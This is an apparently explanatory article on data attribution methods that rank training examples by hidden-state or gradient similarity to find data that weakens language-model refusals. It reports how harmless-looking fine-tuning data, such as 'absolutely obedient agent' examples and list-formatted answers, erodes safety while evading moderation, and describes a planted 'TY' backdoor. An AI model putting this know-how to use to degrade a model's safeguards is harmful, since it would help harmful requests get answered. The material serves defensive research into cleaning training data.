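# Data attribution for finding unsafe training examples

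## The task: finding unsafe examples in a training set

Data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour of a trained model. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on far more text than people can read. Some of that text makes the model less safe, leading it to help with requests it would otherwise have refused or to give biased or abusive answers. A developer who already has a few examples of such text can use data attribution to search for more. The method scores every training example by its similarity to the known cases, and the developer inspects, removes or relabels the examples with the highest scores. Searching for rare examples is worthwhile because even a small amount of unsafe data can produce harmful behaviour, as Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting and Filtering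 Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*.

### How a model learns from an example

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unsafe" might become "un" and "safe". At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text of a training example. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.11. If the probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training reduces the loss by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

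Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text and then adapt it on smaller, more specific sets, a stage known as fine-tuning or post-training. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the response that the model should give, such as "What are the three primary colours?" with an answer that names red, blue and yellow. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim as finding the parameter change Δθ that minimises

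Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), uᵢ the user's message, aᵢ the target response and θ the parameters at the start. Only the response counts towards the sum. Training therefore makes the target response more probable whether that response is a recipe for soup or a recipe for nerve gas.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a human or automatic rater preferred one response, such as a clear explanation of a tax form over a rambling one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before training. A pair is unsafe when, for instance, the preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses it.

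### Overtly harmful and safety-degrading examples

Detection methods perform differently on two kinds of unsafe data. An overtly harmful response contains harmful text, such as bomb-making instructions given to a user who asked for them. A safety-degrading example looks harmless, but training on it weakens the model's refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, a 2025 paper on cleaning fine-tuning data, uses the term "safety-degrading" and reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain such examples, which are hard to recognize from their text.

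Concern about harmless-looking data goes back to the 2023 work of Qi and colleagues. They took two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned them on various small and large datasets, and then put 330 harmful requests to them, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 served as the LLM judge, meaning a general language model with a written rubric in its prompt. It received the policy, the request and the answer, and returned a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of the paper, give these rates before and after fine-tuning:

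| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 overtly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Alpaca and Dolly are public instruction sets that developers used widely at the time, and nobody had put anything malicious into them. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current models. The percentages also depended on the training settings. With Llama-2 on Alpaca, a higher learning rate (the size of each parameter update) and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) did more damage to the model's safety.

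Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples by hand that contained no toxic text. In these, the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and begins its answers with a stock phrase of agreement, even when the user only asks for something funny about cats. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. Neither the moderation tools they tried nor their GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples.

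Moderation classifiers, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, fail here because they are models that label text as safe or unsafe by its content. They should label bomb-making instructions "unsafe" and a list of healthy breakfasts "safe". By the classifier's standard, the label on the breakfast list is correct even if training on the list makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* contrasts moderation classifiers, which judge text by its meaning, with attribution methods, which quantify a data point's effect on the model's output.

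In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the examples in Alpaca that make a fine-tuned model less safe. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset could not identify them. They first used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals, then picked the 100 remaining examples most similar to known harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on those alone. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples produced an ASR of 13%, and the full dataset produced 34.6%. The 100 examples selected by hidden states produced 71%, slightly above the 65.8% from 100 overtly harmful examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

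The experiment shows that harmless-looking examples vary greatly in how much they weaken refusals, and that similarity to harmful text helps predict this. It is weaker evidence for filtering. The model trained only on the 100 examples, five times each, so they affected it far more than they would as part of a full dataset, and a developer who removes them still trains on the rest.

### The formal task

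Let D = {z₁, …, zₙ} be the training set. Some unknown part of it is unsafe and the rest is benign. The developer also has a target set T = {t₁, …, tₘ}, a much smaller collection of examples known to be unsafe. A function φ turns any example into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The simplest score for a training example z is its average similarity to the targets:

s(z) = (1/m) · Σⱼ cos(φ(z), φ(tⱼ))

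The developer sorts D by this score and takes the K highest-scoring examples. Variants compare z with an average of the targets, or with the centres of several clusters of targets, but are otherwise the same.

The sizes vary enormously. He and colleagues used 10 target examples by default. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used 43,469 to search Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the top 20%, or about 188,000. A retraining test in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, used a K of 30.

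The exact contribution of one example is the difference between the model trained with it and the model trained without it. Measuring this for every example in Tulu 3 would take nearly a million training runs. Similarity is a substitute that needs much less compute, and its quality depends on φ. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, the later version of the paper by Pan and colleagues, names the two usual choices for φ, hidden states and gradients.

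A hidden state is the vector that a layer of the model computes for a token. It depends on the token and on the text before it, so the token "bank" has one hidden state in "they fished from the river bank" and another in "she borrowed money from the bank". Texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to have hidden states that point in similar directions.

A gradient measures how the loss on an example would change if each parameter rose slightly. For example, if a model has two parameters, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second, the gradient is (3, −1). A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first parameter falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.01. Real models have billions of parameters, and their gradients have one entry for each. If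 two examples have similar gradients, a small training step on one will, to a first approximation, also lower the loss on the other.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, −1) and (6, −2) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. For (3, −1) and (1, 3), the dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are unrelated. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

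### How to measure success

Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples contains 20 unsafe ones, and 15 of these are in the top 50 of the ranked list (K = 50). Precision is the share of the selected examples that are unsafe, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of the unsafe examples that are selected, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Increasing K never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision, so the developer throws away more good data.

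Two further measures, AUPRC and ROC-AUC, cover the whole ranking and so do not depend on K. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as K grows. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about the share of unsafe examples in the data, here 0.02, for a random one. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

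ROC-AUC and AUPRC can differ greatly when unsafe examples are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are unsafe, and they rank directly below the top 49 examples, which are all safe. Each unsafe example then outranks 931 of the 980 safe ones, so ROC-AUC is 0.95. But AUPRC is only about 0.17, and a reviewer who reads the first 49 examples finds nothing unsafe. ROC-AUC is more informative on balanced data. Reddy and colleagues used it on a set of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. Gradient similarity to a model's harmful answers gave an ROC-AUC of 0.865 for one Mistral model and 0.604 for one Qwen model.

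All four measures need labels marking which examples are unsafe. For overtly harmful text, researchers can get these labels by mixing known harmful examples into a benign set. Safety-degrading examples rarely come with labels, because the harm lies in what training on them does to the model. For these, researchers usually remove the flagged examples, retrain and compare the ASR.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are seldom comparable across papers, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable. In their Alpaca experiment, He et al. report an ASR of 71% when they count only answers that a GPT-3.5 judge scored 5, and 94.6% when they count every answer without a refusal phrase. The attacks also differ. He et al. simply posed 520 harmful requests, whereas Reddy et al., in one of their two tests, appended to each request a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to break the model's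 refusal. Even for Llama-2-7b-Chat fine-tuned for one pass over Alpaca, Qi et al. report an ASR of 16.1% and He et al. report 34.6%, with different test requests, judges and data preparation.

### Three uses

Developers can screen data before training, using an existing collection of unsafe responses as the target set. Reddy and colleagues suggest, for example, that a laboratory could screen newly collected tool-use examples before merging them into a larger training mixture.

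After training, a developer can also start from the model's own bad outputs and trace them back to the training examples responsible. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model, began during DPO training to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, identified the data points responsible, filtered them out and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* applies tracing to harmful content and also to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data.

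Auditing examines whole data sources rather than single examples. Most post-training sets combine many smaller collections, and the scores show which collections the suspect data are concentrated in. When Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, they removed 7.9% of one collection of maths problems and 19.4% of another. They also propose scoring a mixture against sycophantic (flattering) responses to find the subsets that most reinforce sycophancy, though their experiments cover only general safety.

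### Why search by example

A moderation classifier needs labelled texts to train on, and Pan and colleagues object that it is also limited to harm categories fixed in advance. Similarity search needs neither a labelled training set nor predefined categories. A developer whose model has started to give dangerous advice on medicine doses can collect ten such answers and rank the training data by similarity to them, without first naming or defining the category.

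Some evidence suggests that a narrow target set can find training examples that affect safety beyond the set's own subject. He and colleagues used ten default targets that all concerned illegal activities, and the examples they selected with these targets raised the attack success rate (ASR) on test requests from several categories of harm.

A training example can also resemble the query in ways unrelated to harm. A harmful answer written as a numbered list resembles other numbered lists as well as other harmful answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that influence functions, a standard gradient-based attribution method, often return training data that match the query only in syntax or in some other irrelevant respect. A developer therefore has good reason to read a sample of the top-ranked examples before deleting them.

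## Scoring examples by hidden states

The simplest attribution methods use a hidden state as φ(z), the vector that represents an example. Most need only a forward pass, in which the model reads the text and computes its hidden states, and no gradients. He and colleagues used a basic version to select the 100 Alpaca examples that badly weakened Llama-2's refusals. Later methods change which layer or tokens the hidden states come from, or how they compare the vectors.

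### From hidden state to ranking

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Join the prompt and response of a target example into one text and run it through the model.
2. Keep the hidden state that the final layer computes for the last token of the response.
3. Do the same for every training example.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each training example and each target, or between each training example and the mean of the targets.
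5. Sort the training examples by similarity.

The last token is the natural choice because it is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole example.

Suppose hidden states had three entries (those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, have 896). The target, an answer explaining how to forge a signature, has the hidden state (0.8, 0.6, 0). Training example A, a guide to copying old handwriting, has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and training example B, a poem about the sea, has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and B scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so A ranks above B.

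When there were several targets, He and colleagues selected the training examples most similar to each one separately. Averaging the targets first requires fewer comparisons but can change the ranking. For example, the mean of the targets (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, −0.8) is (0.4, 0.6, −0.4). An exact copy of the first target has a similarity of 0.82 to this mean, while a training example that points in the same direction as the mean scores 1, although it matches neither target.

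Plain similarity can also give an example a high score just because it shares the target's subject. If the target explains how to pick a lock, a refusal to explain lock-picking may have a similar hidden state. Training on the refusal would make the model safer, so the refusal should rank near the bottom.

### Which layer to read

The model uses the final layer's hidden state to predict the next token, so that layer may not be the best place to look for signs of compliance or refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* therefore proposes a method, LARF, that first searches for a "safety-sensitive" layer, where a small change to the weights has the largest effect on how often the model refuses.

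The test uses harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model is close to the border between answering and refusing these prompts, so small changes can tip it either way. For each layer ℓ, LARF multiplies the weights by 1 + α and counts the refusals, c⁺(α), then multiplies the original weights by 1 − α and counts again, c⁻(α). The sensitivity of the layer is

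k = max [c⁺(α) − c⁻(α)] / α, for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2

If strengthening a layer by 10% gave 60 refusals and weakening it by 10% gave 40, the value for α = 0.1 would be 20 / 0.1 = 200. LARF selects the layer with the highest k. The search starts at layer 11 because earlier experiments had found little safety-related behaviour before it. α goes no higher than 0.2 because larger changes made many layers behave erratically. LARF selected layer 13 in Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.

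LARF then uses two reference sets with the same harmful requests. In one, each request has a harmful answer; in the other, it has a refusal. Each refusal is a safe anchor, a safe response to the same request as a target example, which allows the method to subtract what the two have in common. With r(z) for the hidden state at the end-of-text token, and r_unsafe and r_safe for the averages of the two sets, the score is

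s(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

Suppose hidden states had just two entries, the first for subject matter and the second for compliance. (Real entries seldom have such clear meanings.) Let r_unsafe be (0.8, 0.6) and r_safe be (0.8, −0.6). A text that shares the subject and is neutral on compliance, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 to both, so it scores 0. A compliant text at (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.96 and 0, so it scores 0.96. In the LARF experiments, leaving out the safe anchors made the ranking worse at both ends. The 1,000 highest-ranked Alpaca examples did less damage to Llama3, and the 1,000 lowest-ranked did considerably more.

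The main experiment fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly that each method scored highest, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests. A higher ASR means the method was better at finding safety-degrading examples. With Llama3.1 and Alpaca, LARF's selection produced an ASR of 49.5% on DirectHarm4, a set of requests that fine-tuned models are especially prone to answer, compared with 22.5% for random selection. LARF had the highest ASR in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and request set, and tied for the highest in one. GradSafe, a gradient-based method, beat it in the other two, both with Llama3 and Dolly.

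The choice of layer also mattered. When the researchers repeated the selection for Llama3 on Alpaca with each layer from 11 to 31, layer 13 gave the highest ASR on all three tests. This is good support for the selection rule, but it comes from the same few models and datasets as the other experiments.

### Scoring along a compliance direction

LARF measures how close an example is to harmful answers and to refusals. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far an example would shift the model from refusing towards complying.

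They arrived at this by studying how fine-tuning on benign data changes Llama3. They computed one direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separates compliant responses from refusals. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was close to 0. After fine-tuning, the hidden states of harmful requests had moved far in the compliance direction but only slightly in the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model can still recognize a harmful request but is more likely to comply with it.

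The compliance direction v is a difference of averages. For 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, they average the hidden states over all tokens of each response and compute

v = mean h(harmful answers) − mean h(refusals)

They choose the layer where this direction best separates the two kinds of response. They measure separation as B / (B + W), where B is the variation between the two groups along v and W is the variation within them. If harmful answers average 2 along v and refusals average −2, and both groups have a variance of 1, the measure is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. With a variance of 16, it falls to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. This rule needs only the hidden states of the reference pairs, whereas LARF has to generate responses with altered weights.

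The selected layers were 14 for Llama3, 14 for Llama3.1 and 19 for Qwen2.5, each numbered one higher than LARF's. The difference may be only in the numbering, since LARF uses the output of its selected layer. The two selection rules are unrelated, but they picked the same or adjacent layers in all three models.

Each training example then receives the score

s(z) = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where v has been scaled to length 1, y′ is the response in the training data and y is the response that the model would have given to the same prompt. Suppose y′ lies at 2.5 along the compliance direction. If the model's own response lies at 1, the example scores 1.5; if it already lies at 2.5, the score is 0, because the example would teach the model nothing new in this respect.

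Generating y for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace h(y) with the hidden state of the prompt's last token. To check the approximation, they computed average scores for groups of compliant and refusing responses from seven datasets and compared them with GPT-4's compliance ratings. The correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. But these scores are group averages, and the researchers had built some of the groups from stock phrases of agreement or refusal. It is harder to rank individual Alpaca examples, nearly all of which are compliant.

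The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples. The first three columns of figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran LARF themselves. The last column gives LARF's result from its original paper.

| Model and data | Random | LARF | DataShield | LARF, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 36.75% | 50.50% | 63.75% | 52.00% |
| Llama3, Dolly | 37.00% | 81.50% | 91.00% | 79.25% |
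| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 26.25% | 38.25% | 47.00% | 49.50% |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 21.50% | 82.75% | 84.75% | 84.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.25% | 45.25% | 45.50% | 44.50% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.75% | 76.00% | 83.50% | 83.75% |

DataShield is ahead in every row in its own experiments, but it has a clear lead over LARF's original results only on Llama3. The last column is a rough guide because the training set-ups differ, but it suggests that DataShield's advantage over LARF is smaller and less general than DataShield's own experiments imply. Both methods are far better than random selection.

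A single direction may also be too simple. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, a different paper with the same name, object that safety may involve several directions in the hidden-state space, which one average cannot capture. They take the hidden states of harmful answers and compute the few directions that account for most of their squared length. Together these directions span an "unsafe subspace", and refusals give a "safe subspace" in the same way. For a hidden state h and a subspace with basis U, the alignment is

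a(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

The alignment of a hidden state h with a subspace is the share of h's squared length that lies inside the subspace. For example, if the subspace is spanned by the first two of three axes, (0, 0.6, 0.8) has an alignment of 0.36 and (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an alignment of 1. An example's score is its alignment with the unsafe subspace minus its alignment with the safe one, averaged over three models.

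Wu et al. compute their scores with three models because they doubt that one model's scores are reliable for another. He et al. had found that scores transfer partly between models. Examples selected with Llama-2-7B's hidden states raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples, but the gap was smaller for Gemma-7B, at 49.3% compared with 34.2%. Wu et al. tested their scores on four models that were not used to compute them. For one of these, Phi-3-medium, filtering Alpaca with the subspace scores gave an ASR of 17.2% on one test, compared with 26.3% for LARF and 62.0% without filtering.

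Wu and colleagues also score segments within a response. Because the model reads left to right, the hidden states of harmless sentences that follow a dangerous one still carry traces of it and look unsafe. The researchers therefore score each token by the change in alignment since the previous token, and give each segment its highest token score.

### Preference pairs

A single hidden state cannot represent a preference pair, which contains both an accepted response and a rejected one. The method that Goodfire published for DPO data uses a difference instead:

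d(z) = h(accepted response) − h(rejected response)

Here h is the hidden state of the model before DPO, averaged over the response tokens. Because both responses answer the same prompt, much of their shared subject matter cancels out in d. If the accepted response has h = (0.9, 0.5) and the rejected one has h = (0.1, 0.5), then d is (0.8, 0).

The target is also a difference between average hidden states. In the OLMo 2 7B case, the harmful requests came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. For one such request, the researchers take the model's responses from before and after DPO, run both through the pre-DPO model, and subtract the average hidden state for the pre-DPO response from the average for the post-DPO response. The result represents the change in behaviour. They then score each preference pair by the cosine similarity between its own difference and this one.

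Goodfire's researchers averaged the target over 150 requests to make it more reliable. They had generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without a formatting instruction, from the models before and after DPO. They kept the prompts that drew toxic answers only from the model after DPO, and only when the formatting instruction was present. Goodfire calls the averaged vector a probe, though it involves no training, unlike the small classifiers trained on hidden states that the word often refers to.

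The researchers selected the layer by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. Of layers 16 to 26, layers 19 and 20 worked best, and they chose layer 20. Adding twice the probe vector to the earlier model raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% when the request had a formatting instruction, but hardly changed the rate without one. The vector therefore affects the specific behaviour they wanted to trace. The stronger evidence comes from retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, which reduced the behaviour by 63%.

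Goodfire also published summaries of the pairs at both ends of the ranking. In the five highest, with scores of 0.57 to 0.59, the accepted response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest, with scores of −0.57 to −0.63, the accepted response refuses and the rejected one complies. One of these lowest-ranked prompts asks for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which poses little danger. The ranking seems to follow compliance and refusal more than the harmfulness of the request, much as Zhang and colleagues' account of fine-tuning would suggest.

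The same differences can help a developer who does not yet know what to look for. The researchers took random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, computed the similarity between every prompt and every pair, and grouped the prompts and pairs that had similar patterns. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with training pairs that rewarded compliance. Others showed bolder formatting and longer replies to greetings. A person still has to read each group and decide whether it is a problem.

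### Adding the gradient of the hidden state

A hidden state describes the text so far but not what training would change. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* adds this information with representation gradient tracing (RepT), which uses the gradient with respect to a hidden state instead of the model's parameters. This gradient has only as many entries as the hidden state.

For each example RepT joins two vectors end to end:

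φ(z) = [H(last prompt token), g(first response token)]

The hidden state H represents the request. The gradient g represents how to change a hidden state to make the response more likely to begin as it does in the data. The score is the cosine similarity between the φ of a training example and the φ of a bad output. Its numerator is H·H′ + g·g′, so without further scaling, the part with larger entries has more influence on the score. RepT takes both parts from the layer whose hidden states differ most from the previous layer's, or from the last layer if no single layer stands out.

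The experiments planted bad examples in clean data and tested whether RepT could recover them. The first mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The second used 5,000 examples and gave 5% of them a backdoor, with the prefix "TY" in the prompt and a response of altered sentiment. The third put 100 factual errors among 900 clean examples, teaching the model, for instance, that the symbol for silver is Na. The researchers ran all of them on Llama2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, with six gradient-based methods for comparison. They measured AUPRC over the top of the ranking:

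| Task | RepT | Best gradient-based result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.728 |
| Backdoor | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| Factual errors | 0.932 to 0.998 | 0.748 |

A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the first two tasks, so the other methods were close to chance on the backdoor.

RepT can also score single tokens in a training example. It adds up the normalised gradients of all tokens in the bad output, then takes the dot product of this sum with each training token's gradient. When a model answered that element 47 is Na, the highest-scoring token in the training text was the false "Na".

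These near-perfect results are partly due to the planted data. The harmful requests came from a different source than the everyday instructions around them, and every backdoored prompt began with the same two letters. The hidden state of the last prompt token may be enough to detect much of this difference, although the researchers found that H and g together did better than either alone. The tests did not include safety-degrading examples, whose prompts and responses look like the rest of the data.

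It is unclear which tokens to use. Combining the features of all tokens made RepT less accurate, but Goodfire and Zhang and colleagues both average over the whole response. Averaging may work better for a target such as compliance, which can show throughout a response, than for matching a specific prompt and opening.

### Encoders trained for attribution

The methods so far use hidden states that the model learned in order to predict text. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate model to produce vectors for attribution. Their system, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a 30-million-parameter model that converts each text into a vector of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

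AirRep learns from actual training runs. Sun and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on each, and recorded how well each resulting model predicted a set of held-out texts. For any held-out text, they could then say which of two subsets had been more useful. They trained AirRep to give the more useful subset a higher score, using the loss

L = −Σ w log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

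The sum runs over pairs in which subset i was more useful than subset j. Their scores are fᵢ and fⱼ, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as fᵢ rises above fⱼ. The weight w is 0 when the measured difference in usefulness is so small that it may be due to chance, and otherwise grows with that difference up to a limit.

AirRep scores a whole subset with a weighted average that gives more weight to examples with strong similarities, whether positive or negative. If three examples have similarity scores of 3, 0 and 0, their ordinary average is 1. AirRep gives the first a weight of about 0.91, so the subset scores about 2.7. Sun and colleagues chose this method because they observed that each test text depends on only a few training examples, while the rest add noise.

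They evaluated the result with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the effects a method predicts for many training subsets with the actual effects of training on them. LDS is a rank correlation, multiplied here by 100. The table lists SafeRLHF separately because its responses are labeled safe or unsafe.

| Vector for each example | LDS, average of four datasets | LDS, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
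| Last-layer hidden states | 3.86 | 11.94 |
| GTE-Small before training | 7.65 | 26.80 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 9.98 | 24.94 |
| Gradients (LoGra, larger version) | 18.45 | 26.82 |
| AirRep | 26.23 | 46.08 |

Last-layer hidden states did worse than counting words. This is a poor result for the basic procedure, but the test differs from a search for unsafe data. It measures the loss on ordinary test texts rather than the refusal rate, and its hidden-state method uses neither a middle layer nor safe anchors. AirRep led on this test, but a developer would still need to show that its highest-scoring examples weaken refusals.

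### Does similarity predict the effect of training?

He et al. hypothesized that examples close to harmful ones would change the model in similar ways during training, but this isn't guaranteed. Last-token matching gives two training examples the same score if they have the same hidden state at their last token, even if training on them would change the model by very different amounts. For example, if the model already gives every token of the first response a probability near 1, the gradient on that response is close to zero and training on it changes almost nothing. The second response may contain several improbable tokens and produce a large update.

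Their experiments with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how badly the ranking can fail. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 problems most similar to harmful examples gave an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 41.0% for 100 random problems and 47.3% for the 100 least similar. A developer who removed the top-ranked problems would therefore have kept the more damaging ones.

On Alpaca, ranking by hidden states worked, but partly because it picked up on the format of the text. The top-ranked examples were all lists or bullet points, and list formatting turned out to weaken refusals by itself. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses of 100 random examples as lists, the ASR after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. One possible reason is that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, and training on lists makes the model more likely to begin with "1." than with an apology.

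Training on 100 random lists from Alpaca produced an ASR of 39.4%, well below the 71% from the lists selected using hidden states. So the similarity scores contained some information about the effect of training beyond the format. Zhang and colleagues also found patterns of form and task among the examples their method flagged, which were more often open-ended questions and tended to have longer responses.

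In maths problems, the same features may have little to do with safety. GSM8K consists of short word problems with worked solutions, so its examples vary much less in subject and format than Alpaca's, and the remaining differences in their hidden states may be unrelated to compliance. He and colleagues attribute the failure of hidden-state scoring to the lack of a direct link between hidden states and parameter updates, and ranking by gradients did put the more damaging problems at the top.

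## Scoring examples by gradients

Gradient-based methods use the gradient of the loss on an example as φ(z) and compare it with the gradients of the targets. This takes more computation than reading hidden states because it requires a backward pass after the forward pass, working from the last layer to the first to compute how each parameter affects the loss. But the score has a direct interpretation as an estimate of how much a training step on one example would lower the loss on another.

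### What one training step does

Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(t) the gradient of the loss on a target t. A training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g(z)

When the parameters change only a little, the loss on t changes by about the dot product of its own gradient and that change:

ℓ(t; θ′) ≈ ℓ(t; θ) + g(t) · (θ′ − θ)

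Substituting the first line into the second gives the basic result of this approach:

ℓ(t; θ) − ℓ(t; θ′) ≈ η g(t) · g(z)

The left side is the fall in the loss on the target. Suppose g(z) = (3, −1), g(t) = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. The step changes the two parameters by −0.03 and +0.01, so the loss on t changes by 2 × (−0.03) + 1 × 0.01 = −0.05. The formula gives the same fall, since the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5 and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05.

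If t is a harmful answer, a lower loss means the model is more likely to give it. A training example with a large positive dot product therefore pushes the model towards the harmful answer. An example with a negative dot product, such as a refusal, might push it away.

He and colleagues use this derivation to justify their gradient scores. It holds for one small step on one example, starting from the current parameters. Fine-tuning takes many steps, each on a batch of examples, and the gradients change along the way, but He and colleagues compute them only for the model before fine-tuning. When they trained on the 100 GSM8K maths problems that their method ranked highest, batches of 10 or 20 damaged safety much more than batches of 50. They expected this, because an update on a small batch stays closer to the gradients of its individual examples. But smaller batches also mean more updates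 for the same 100 examples, which could explain part of the difference.

### Adding up over checkpoints

TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, covers more of the training run. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and adds up the estimated effects:

s(z, t) = Σ_c η_c g_c(t) · g_c(z)

Here g_c is a gradient at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate there. If the dot products at three checkpoints are 5, 2 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.01 throughout, the total is 0.06. The training example helped the model learn the target early on and slightly hindered it later.

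The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect the scores. In the insecure-code test by Reddy and colleagues, the ROC-AUC of 0.865 came from a Mistral model that had already trained on insecure code. Gradients from the same model before that training gave 0.431, slightly worse than chance. Developers can use the later model to trace a bad behaviour after training, but they have only the starting model when screening data beforehand.

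### Why most methods normalise

He et al. found that raw gradient dot products favoured short texts and gave results that were hard to interpret. A likely reason is that the loss on a response is often an average over its tokens. A response with a single token whose gradient is (3, −1) has that same gradient overall. If a response has two tokens with gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3), they partly cancel, and the average is the shorter vector (1, 1). Longer responses tend to have more of this cancelling, and so shorter gradient vectors.

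Normalising the gradients can change the ranking. For a target gradient of (0.8, 0.6), the short response has a dot product of 1.8 and the longer one has 1.4, so the short response ranks first. Their cosine similarities are 0.57 and 0.99, so after normalisation the longer response ranks first.

Normalised scores can still be related to an example's length. SimpleLoRIF, the method that Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, also divides by the lengths of the vectors. In six of the 11 largest subsets, the examples it removed were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. In the other five, they ranged from 5% shorter to 11% longer. Short answers may weaken refusals more, or the score may still have some bias towards them.

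Normalisation also discards the size of the gradient, which is tiny for an example that the model already predicts well. A normalised gradient score therefore estimates the direction in which an example pushes the model, but not how strongly.

### LESS and GradSafe

LESS (Xia et al., 2024) was built to choose instruction-tuning data for a particular task, such as answering exam questions. It normalises gradients and makes two other changes to the basic score.

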